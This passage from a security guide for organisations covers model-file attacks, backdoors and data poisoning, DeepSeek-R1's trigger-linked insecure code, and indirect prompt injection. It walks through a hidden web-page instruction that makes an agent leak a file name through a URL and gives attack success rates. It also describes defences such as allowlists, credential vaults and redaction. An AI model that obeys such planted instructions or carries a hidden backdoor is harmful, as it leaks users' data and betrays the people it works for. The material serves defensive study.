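To share a model, developers save its parameters in a file, and for years most of them used *pickle*, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025). These instructions can call almost any Python function, so a malicious file can run a command on the computer that loads it. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

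*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists other formats that can run injected code, including joblib, dill and H5. In practice, almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, use pickle.

Hugging Face released a safer format, *safetensors*, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds only parameter values, not instructions, so loading it cannot call a function. GGUF, a 2023 format common for language models, also holds only data.

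In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier count included old ones. The two figures therefore don't show how much pickle use fell overall. New models do seem to use pickle much less, though OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM still publish some pickle files. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, so an organisation should check which of the two its software loads.

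### What safe loaders and scanners miss

When PyTorch, the main software library for building models, loads a pickle file, it now refuses by default to call functions outside a short approved list, but many legitimate models need functions that aren't on it. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one file that PyTorch would refuse to load. Users who need such a model have to add the missing functions to the list themselves, without guidance on which are safe, or switch the protection off. Some libraries switch it off for them. PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, instead uses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

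Scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on 715 files, including 706 that the researchers had inspected by hand without finding anything malicious.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Scanned harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The other nine files contained attacks. None of the scanners could scan the seven with unusual packaging, and ModelScan scanned the remaining two without flagging either.

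Hugging Face scans model files with PickleScan. Of 8,859 recent files with a scan result on the site, about a third were labeled "caution" and 21 were labeled "unsafe". All 21 were harmless. The sample contained only popular files, so the "unsafe" label may be more accurate for less popular ones. However, engineers who see a warning on about a third of files will probably stop reading the warnings.

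The false alarms arise because harmless models and attacks can use the same Python functions. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues developed, records what a file would do with each suspicious function without carrying it out. A language model then judges whether the use looks legitimate. In a larger test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. With 92 malicious files, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

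Suppose a company checks 1,000 pickle files and one is malicious. At these rates, PickleScan would flag about 250 harmless files along with it, and DITTO would flag about seven. If a safetensors version exists, the company can avoid the problem by using that instead.

### What has turned up on public model sites

Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the machine. A more recent attack worked without pickle files. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that the security firm found on 7 May 2026. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script only appeared to load a model, and on Windows it downloaded a program that collected browser passwords,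 cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials.

The fake model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The number of victims is therefore unknown, and popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine.

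HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with a nearly identical script, five of which had GGUF in their names. GGUF protects against code hidden in the model file, but not against a separate script that the user runs from the same repository.

An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model under the old model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes a case that is harder to notice. When a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so downloads keep working. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model without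 any interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the model, they gained access to the machine that ran it. On Google's service they reached a container with limited access, while on Microsoft's they obtained the permissions of the model's endpoint. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names.

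Google now scans daily for models with missing accounts and blocks their deployment, but in September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano still considered the general problem unsolved. They advise organisations to request a specific version of a model instead of the latest, to check important models and keep their own copies, and to search their code for names that someone else could register.

An autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models. An intruder who did alter one could distribute it under the model's real name from its publisher's real account.

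### How unwanted behaviour gets into the parameters

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only under conditions they chose, for example when the context contains a certain phrase, called the *trigger*. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so it can pass ordinary tests.

An attacker can fine-tune a backdoor into an existing model and publish the result as an improved version. The attacker can also publish a malicious *adapter*, a small file of extra parameters that changes how a larger model behaves. The organisation might then combine it with a genuine model from a reputable developer.

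An attacker can also *poison* the developer's training data by adding documents that teach the model the backdoor. Much of that data comes from the public web, where attackers can publish or edit pages. The developer may then release the model without knowing about the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such documents an attacker needs. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much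 clean text as the smallest.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the study's average length. In the experiment, 250 documents were enough, which is 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that worked in the experiment, so getting enough text onto the web would not be the main obstacle.

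The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own large dataset therefore cannot assume that the clean examples will make a few malicious ones harmless.

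The study does not show that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial model with 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action may need more examples. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that developers use to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

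Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully in response to triggers such as the stated year, and the behaviour persisted through safety training. In October, Haryati and Zychlinski's *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) showed that a model that is safe to load can still leak secrets when it runs as an agent.

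### Political words and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

Unwanted behaviour can also arise without an attacker. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran its own copy of the model instead of using DeepSeek's service, so any effect had to come from the model's parameters.

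The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added short descriptions of the customer, unrelated to the tasks, to the model's standing instructions in 121 combinations. They ran each task with each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model, and had another language model rate the security of the code. Without any description, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

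CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage certain groups. It suggests that training to comply with Chinese political rules gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover *emergent misalignment*. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike compared finished models, so it could not determine what in the training caused the difference.

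Some of the difference could be due to chance. Each combination produced only 250 answers, and a gap of 8.2 points between two groups of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 combinations compared with the baseline, three or four gaps that large would probably appear even if the descriptions had no effect. CrowdStrike calls several effects statistically significant but does not say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons.

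The language model that rated the code might also have judged it more harshly when it mentioned Tibet. In a check against a human's ratings, the model correctly identified vulnerable code 91% of the time, but the check covered only 85 answers, too few to rule out a bias on particular topics.

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Chance cannot explain this difference. In some cases the model planned the whole answer in its reasoning before it refused. Its political training clearly affected how it handled programming requests, though the evidence that the training made its code less secure is weaker.

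These results may not apply to the newer models DeepSeek has since released, but they show how a test can miss a problem. The client sends standing instructions and project details with every request, and these may reveal the organisation's name, location or customers. A public benchmark does not include such details. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. A company can also run the same tasks with and without its own details and compare the results.

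### What checksums, signatures and component lists prove

A *checksum* is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone changes the file. An organisation that recorded a model's checksum in June can tell whether the file it downloads in December is the same. This helps only if the checksum comes from somewhere the attacker does not control, since a fake repository can display a checksum that matches its fake file.

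A *digital signature* also shows who published the file. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who registers an abandoned account name does not have the former owner's key, so a customer who checks the signature will notice the swap.

Signatures do not show that a model behaves well. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data, the finished model will still carry a valid signature. LiteLLM's malicious router release in October also had a valid signature, from the company's own system.

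A component list, often called a *software bill of materials*, records what a product contains. For a model, it can include the original model, any adapters, the code that loads the model and the packages that code needs. If researchers find that an adapter is malicious, an organisation can use the list to find which of its systems use that adapter. But a list can name a training dataset correctly without showing that 250 documents in it are poisoned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) therefore recommends using signatures and component lists together with other measures, such as loading models in an isolated environment.

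### How well backdoor scanners work

Backdoor scanners examine the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose backdoors instead made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

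Suppose one in 100 downloaded models has a fixed-output backdoor. If the scanner finds 88% of them and never flags a clean model, a model that passes has about a 1 in 800 chance of having one. This reduction is useful, but it applies only to backdoors like those tested. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

Another method looks for traces that fine-tuning leaves in the parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method flagged every backdoor tested, all in small models. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because their makers had used a different training speed. A correction removed both false alarms, but the threshold for one of the model families was set using only one clean model. The method would probably miss a backdoor that was already in the original model, because it examines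 the changes from fine-tuning.

Some detection methods provide only a hint. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases about deployment in a model whose trigger was a special marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so someone who tried them would have seen normal answers. The hint is useful only if a person finds it suspicious and investigates further.

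Software can watch for signs of a backdoor while the model runs, instead of searching for the trigger in advance. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the calculations inside an adapter and tries to reject prompts that contain a trigger. Its tests covered 75 adapters from a public collection of attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors that distinguished normal from harmful behaviour almost perfectly, but only in models that researchers had built for the purpose.

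### Limiting the damage

Because any of these tests can miss a backdoor, the organisation also has to limit what the model can do. The client can run the model's commands in an isolated environment that contains no real passwords and can connect only to approved addresses. These limits help against harmful commands from any cause, including instructions in a document that mislead a model nobody has tampered with.

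Software can also check each tool call before the client carries it out, as *SilentCall* does for agents with backdoors. The check doesn't need the model's parameters or training data, so an organisation can use it with a provider's model too. The organisation can also plant fake credentials, since any attempt to use one shows that it has leaked.

Network limits do little to stop a model from writing insecure code. If a model writes a login page with a hidden weakness, no suspicious connection occurs until an attacker exploits it, perhaps months later. The organisation has to find such weaknesses by reviewing and testing the code, as it would with code from a new employee.

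### Why running the model locally does not remove this risk

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines is protected from the provider's retention terms, court orders to the provider and breaches of the provider's servers, but the model's parameters stay the same. CrowdStrike saw the effects in a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that sent nothing to DeepSeek.

Running a model locally can add a risk. If the model file is malicious, its code runs on a machine inside the organisation's own network, perhaps one that holds its documents, instead of running first on a provider's machine. The organisation also becomes responsible for checks that a careful provider would have made, such as confirming that the file is genuine.

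In return, the organisation can scan the parameters, keep using the exact version it has tested, and disconnect the machine from the internet. A provider's customers usually cannot do any of these themselves.

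## Why one model leaks data where another does not

A model can leak data even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page, email or document that the model later reads, a technique called prompt injection. Models differ widely in how often they follow such instructions, so switching models changes an organisation's risk of a leak.

### A web page with a hidden request

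Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the delivery terms on a supplier's website. The agent can load web pages and open files in the company's shared folder. The page contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for AI assistants to find the newest file in the folder and add its title to the address of the next page they load. The employee can't see the instruction, but the client puts the page's text into the context, so the model reads it. If the model follows it, the client requests an address ending in the file's title, "december-lunch-menu", and the website's server records it, while the employee still gets a good summary of the delivery terms.

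A lunch menu is harmless, but an attacker could use the same line to request a contract or a password. The trick works because a model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. The client can label the page as untrusted, but the label is just more text for the model to interpret. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this mixing of instructions and data as the root of the problem.

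A leak of this kind requires private data that the agent can reach, text from someone the organisation does not trust, and a way to send data out. In the example, the agent can send data out through the tool for loading web pages, because a web address can carry data. Most coding agents meet all three conditions, since they read the company's project, open web pages and other people's code, and run terminal commands. Replacing the model leaves these conditions in place and changes only how likely the model is to obey the hidden line.

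### 480 visits to a malicious page

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an attack works under conditions that favour the attacker. They built an agent on Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, gave it a tool for web requests and put fake secrets directly into its context. The user's message always asked the agent to summarise a page. The researchers hid their instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. They led the agent to the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

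The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so an organisation that checks only its agent's answers would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

The figure of 423 counts requests that reached the server, whether or not they contained a secret. When the instruction asked for the whole secret, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and the first request contained secret data in 232. When it asked for the secret in four pieces, the agent contacted the server in 185 runs, but only 63 of the first requests contained a recognisable piece. The results for split secrets need some caution because the paper gives a lower leak rate for the first three requests than for the first one alone, which is impossible under its own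 definition.

Later comparisons don't support the suggestion by Lan and colleagues that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports attacks on five models that generate compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, 55.8% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that tried to extract data succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-4o and 2% against Claude. The 88.1% in *Silent Egress* is therefore a poor estimate for a current large model.

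### Comparisons between models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, reported that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

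The announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and 12% against 1% would be a very different risk from 60% against 5%. A reader might suspect a political motive because it also quotes the US Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", though CAISI later reported a better result for another Chinese model, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI had agents work with simulated emails, calendars and documents in which it had inserted attacks with four different goals. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective ones for each model and tested those on new scenarios. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks every time. Next, CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second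 test covered only one goal and one way of delivering the attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hand, making about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its answer concealed this from the user. Attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini failed in all 37. The participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often per attempt.

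The researchers then took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A company that moves from a robust model to a weaker one may therefore become vulnerable to attacks that already exist.

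### Fixed and tailored attacks

Two sets of tests from November 2026 cover three of the same models and give almost opposite results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compares 11 open-weight models running in the same client. Each model received one fixed malicious message in 949 runs, first without and then with an instruction to ignore commands in tool results. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, instead used AI agents to develop attacks against each model. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios, and the last column of the table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

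| Model | Fixed message | Fixed message, with warning | Tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | Not tested |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | Not tested | 34% |

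The client and the message stayed the same, so the differences in the second column come from the models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B obeyed the message in almost a third of runs, while three Chinese models almost never did.

The 99% is the share of scenarios in which Kurakin and colleagues got a model to take an irrelevant but harmless action, such as recording a blood pressure reading, rather than leak data. A model may accept such a request more readily than a request for a password. The number of tries also matters. If each try had an independent 1.4% chance of working, an attacker would succeed in 99% of scenarios after 320 tries. Still, Gemini 4 Argon faced the same number of tries and resisted in 66 scenarios, even though the researchers had switched off Google's additional defences. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes the model, but they also found that the older Gemini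 3.6 Flash resisted in only one scenario.

### Protection that stays with the old model

Some of the old model's resistance may have come from filters that its provider ran. VentureBeat reported a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface in which attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Google also describes several layers of defence around Gemini in Workspace, its office software. A company that replaces either model can't assume that the new provider has equivalent protection.

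CAISI tested the closed American models with their providers' safeguards and the open-weight models without any, as a company would run them on its own servers. Some of GLM-5.2's disadvantage may therefore be due to missing filters, which the company could add itself.

Instructions written for one model may also work less well with another. In Reflection's test, a warning cut the rate at which Inkling obeyed the malicious message from 43.4% to 1.1%, but GPT-OSS-120B still obeyed it in 5.2% of runs. In *Silent Egress*, a similar warning reduced the attack's success from 30 of 30 runs to 20, and marking web content with special tags made no difference. An organisation that switches models may need to rewrite instructions it spent months adjusting to the old one.

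The client matters too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues hid 314 attacks in coding-rule files that Cursor and GitHub Copilot load as guidance. Between 41% and 84% succeeded, depending on the setup, and the attacks worked with several models. In tests that VentureBeat described, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but not in the graphical interface. A good result in one client is therefore weak evidence about another client that uses the same model.

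A model that resists most attacks can still complete fewer tasks when it is attacked. *INFUSE* (2026) compared 19 models and found that attacks compromised only 8.4% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. But the model completed 52.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% without an attack. A retest should therefore record whether the agent finished its work as well as whether it leaked anything.

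### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a company tests its new model in 300 trials with hidden instructions and finds no leaks. If the model leaks with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest leak rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

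The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the company's agents later encounter 10,000 similar attacks, a test with no leaks is compatible with up to about 100 leaks. A model that leaks in one of every 200 trials would pass the test 22% of the time.

The company would need 3,000 clean trials to lower the limit to 0.1%. If one of the original 300 trials had leaked, the limit would be about 1.6%.

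This calculation assumes that the trials resemble the attacks the agents will face. Repeating one malicious page 300 times measures only how the model responds to that page. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an experiment with five malicious tasks. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, almost all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 tries. The model evidently resisted some attacks more consistently than others, so a test needs a variety of attacks as well as many repetitions.

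Real attackers also change their methods when one fails. In the same work, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against a recently updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. More recently, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leaked no data in 949 runs, which puts the upper limit on its leak rate for that one message at about 0.3%, but tailored attacks succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. An attacker can download an open-weight model and practise on it in private.

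The company can run its own test by planting secrets and recording traffic, as it would to check a client, and adding hidden instructions to reveal the secrets. The test should use the same client, instructions and filters that employees will use, and include any fallback model. The company should repeat the test for each new version of a model.

### When a swap makes leaks less likely

A new model can also be safer than the old one, so a company that keeps an old model because it once passed a test may be keeping the more vulnerable one. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. In Reflection's test, the fixed message succeeded in 17.9% of runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash and in none with V4.1 Flash.

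The network limits that help against backdoors also help here, whichever model the organisation uses. In one test, Lan and colleagues let the agent connect only to a short list of approved addresses. The model tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every attempt. Such a list offers less protection if an attacker takes over an approved site or finds one that redirects visitors elsewhere. Blocking terminal commands leaves a similar gap. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that an assistant could write the harmful command into the source code, where it would run the next time the programmer ran the program.

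## Sending the model less

A list of approved addresses can stop a hijacked agent from sending data anywhere else, but the provider still receives everything in the model's context. The organisation can reduce this by leaving out documents the task does not need or, going further, by running the whole job on a local model that queries a remote one only for advice.

### Fetching only what the task and the user need

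Suppose a company connects its assistant to a store of 50,000 documents through one administrator account. An employee with access to only 2,000 of them asks about travel expenses, and the search also returns a passage from a confidential salary review. The model provider receives the passage, and the employee may see it in the answer. A hidden instruction in a web page could also direct the assistant to any of the 50,000 documents.

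If the agent signs in as the employee instead, the document store applies the employee's own permissions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends this over shared administrator accounts, along with separate accounts for reading and writing. It also recommends that ordinary software, not the model, check what is being requested and whether the user is entitled to it. Telling the model to ignore confidential passages does not help, because the provider has already received them.

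The search should apply the employee's permissions before it ranks the results. If it picks the ten best passages and then removes those the employee isn't allowed to open, the model might receive only two or three and give a poor answer.

In the example, a hijacked agent can reach 96% fewer documents. The amount of data the provider receives falls by less, since a search returns only a few passages anyway. Permissions also don't reduce what an outside embedding model receives when it indexes the documents. Limits based on the task can be too strict, since a coding agent confined to one folder will not find a fault in another.

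### Shorter sessions

Because the client resends the whole conversation each time, shorter sessions greatly reduce the total. Splitting the earlier fifty-turn example (20,000 fixed tokens and 2,000 new ones per turn) into five sessions of ten changes the figures as follows:

| | One session of 50 turns | Five sessions of 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens sent | 3,550,000 | 1,550,000 |
| Largest request | 120,000 | 40,000 |
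| Distinct content over all sessions | 120,000 | 120,000 |

An intruder who obtains a single request now gets at most a third of the material. A password that the model reads in turn 10 appears in one request instead of 41. But the provider receives the same distinct content as before, and it can put the sessions back together because they come from the same account. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests privacy methods on the assumption that the provider may store all of a customer's requests and analyse them together.

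The figures in the table also hold only if no session needs anything from an earlier one. If each of the four later sessions starts with 10,000 tokens of old notes and files, the total rises to 1.95 million tokens and the largest request to 50,000. The saving disappears if those sessions start with an average of 50,000 tokens, the average length of the full history at the four restarts. A restart works best between unrelated tasks. In the middle of a task, the model may have to search for the same files again or may undo a decision it no longer has a record of.

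A new session also keeps the earlier conversation from reaching a second provider that the company tries out.

### Keys the model never reads

An agent that works with GitHub or a database needs a credential, such as an API key. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys in unencrypted environment variables, settings that programs on the machine can read. If the agent runs a command that prints these settings, the key enters the context and reaches the model's provider.

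A *credential vault* keeps the key in a separate program. In the healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), the agent sends a request without a key to a proxy running beside it. The proxy checks the request's destination and size, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but cannot copy the key. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a stricter version that gives the agent permission for one narrowly defined action, but so far it presents only a prototype and a plan for testing it.

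Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's own vault on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the isolated environment that Corvic provides for agents and gave it access to one outside service at a time, either GitHub or FRED, a database of economic statistics. They made 16 checks, writing down the expected result of each beforehand. The code looked for keys in the environment variables and in 12 common file locations. It also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, so a key attached to the wrong request would have appeared in the reply. As a control, it called GitHub to confirm that the vault was supplying a key.

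All 16 checks gave the expected result. GitHub recognised the account even though the code contained no key, and the three websites received no key. The call to FRED failed because the vault did not put the key in the part of the request where FRED requires it. The researchers scored security separately from whether a connection worked, so this failure does not count against the 16.

The result shows that the design can work, but the vendor chose the checks, which involved only one working connection. The researchers did not test what happens if a service redirects the request to another site.

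They also rated the risk of several threats on a scale up to 25. By their estimate, the vault cuts the risk of keys being pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but it cuts the risk of keys having too many rights only from 20 to 15. An agent that is allowed to delete a project can do so through the vault without seeing the key. The organisation still has to limit what each key can do and require a person's approval for deletions or payments.

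Storing keys in a vault does little to reduce the quality of a model's work, since the model can use a service without reading the key. But a vault protects only the keys that someone has moved into it, not a password left in a file that the model opens.

### Replacing names and numbers

A model can usually draft a reply to a customer without the customer's real name. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches each request for names, phone numbers and other personal details before it leaves the organisation. The software replaces each detail with a placeholder such as "PERSON_1" and keeps a list of the originals, so it can restore them in the model's answer.

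The same detail always gets the same placeholder, so the model can tell that two sentences concern the same person. But the software gives "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different placeholders, so the model might mistake one man for two. With an agent, the client also has to restore the original details in every tool call, or a command would look for a file that does not exist.

Yashwant and colleagues tested four versions on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. A version that relied on fixed patterns and the applicant's known name caught 88.9% of the details but missed all 100 referees' names, because a name has no fixed format. The three versions that added a name-recognition model caught all 900. The fastest of these took about 13 milliseconds, while the language model took about nine seconds to answer.

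The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the software would work on real documents. The CVs all had the same layout, and the referees had only five different names between them. The researchers had also added a list of exceptions, without which the software would have treated "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person's name.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 more realistic documents, and the results were much worse. Its score, which has a maximum of 1, rewards a model for hiding sensitive text and penalises it for hiding too much. The best small models scored 0.58, and the most capable models, working with editing tools, averaged 0.71. Many of those capable models run on a provider's servers, so using one as the filter would send that provider the unredacted text.

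Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what is sensitive. The 85 participants in the same study hid 89.4% of the details that are always sensitive, such as access keys, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on the context. Some people hid nearly all of the second kind and others almost none. An organisation therefore has to write its own rules, and it should check what its tool covers. In the comparison in *SurrogateShield* (2026), Microsoft's widely used tool Presidio did not support access keys, postal addresses or the names of organisations. (*SurrogateShield* itself inserts realistic substitutes instead of placeholders.)

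Estimates of how much redaction lowers answer quality vary. In *PAPILLON* (2024), Li, Raghuram and colleagues sent real users' questions to GPT-4o-mini with and without personal details. Redaction cut the share of answers that a judging model rated good enough from 88.2% to 77.2%. *Redakto* (2026) reports no substantial loss of quality for most texts.

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) measured how much sensitive detail they could remove from each message without making the answer worse. They could delete 85.7% of it from everyday requests to GPT-5, but only 19.3% when the requests went to a very small Qwen model. A company that switches to a weaker model may therefore have to reveal more to get a usable answer.

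Their method is designed for measurement, and a company could not install it as a filter. It compares each answer with the answer to the original message, so the model has to receive the original first. When the researchers asked models to predict which details they could do without, the models usually kept more than they needed.

Redacted text can still identify someone. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) estimates how many people fit a description by multiplying a population by the share with each trait. Suppose a message contains no names but reveals that its writer is a nurse who is pregnant with twins and lives in a city of one million. If 1% of residents are nurses, 2% of those nurses are pregnant and 3% of the pregnant nurses expect twins, only six people fit the description.

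Zhou and colleagues report a more reassuring result. Two models that tried to guess the deleted details from the remaining text succeeded only 2.7% to 7.7% of the time, depending on the dataset. But these models had only the text. A provider also has the account holder's name, so replacing the company's own name with a placeholder doesn't hide it from the provider. An unusual product design or piece of code can also identify a project despite placeholders.

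### A local model that asks for advice

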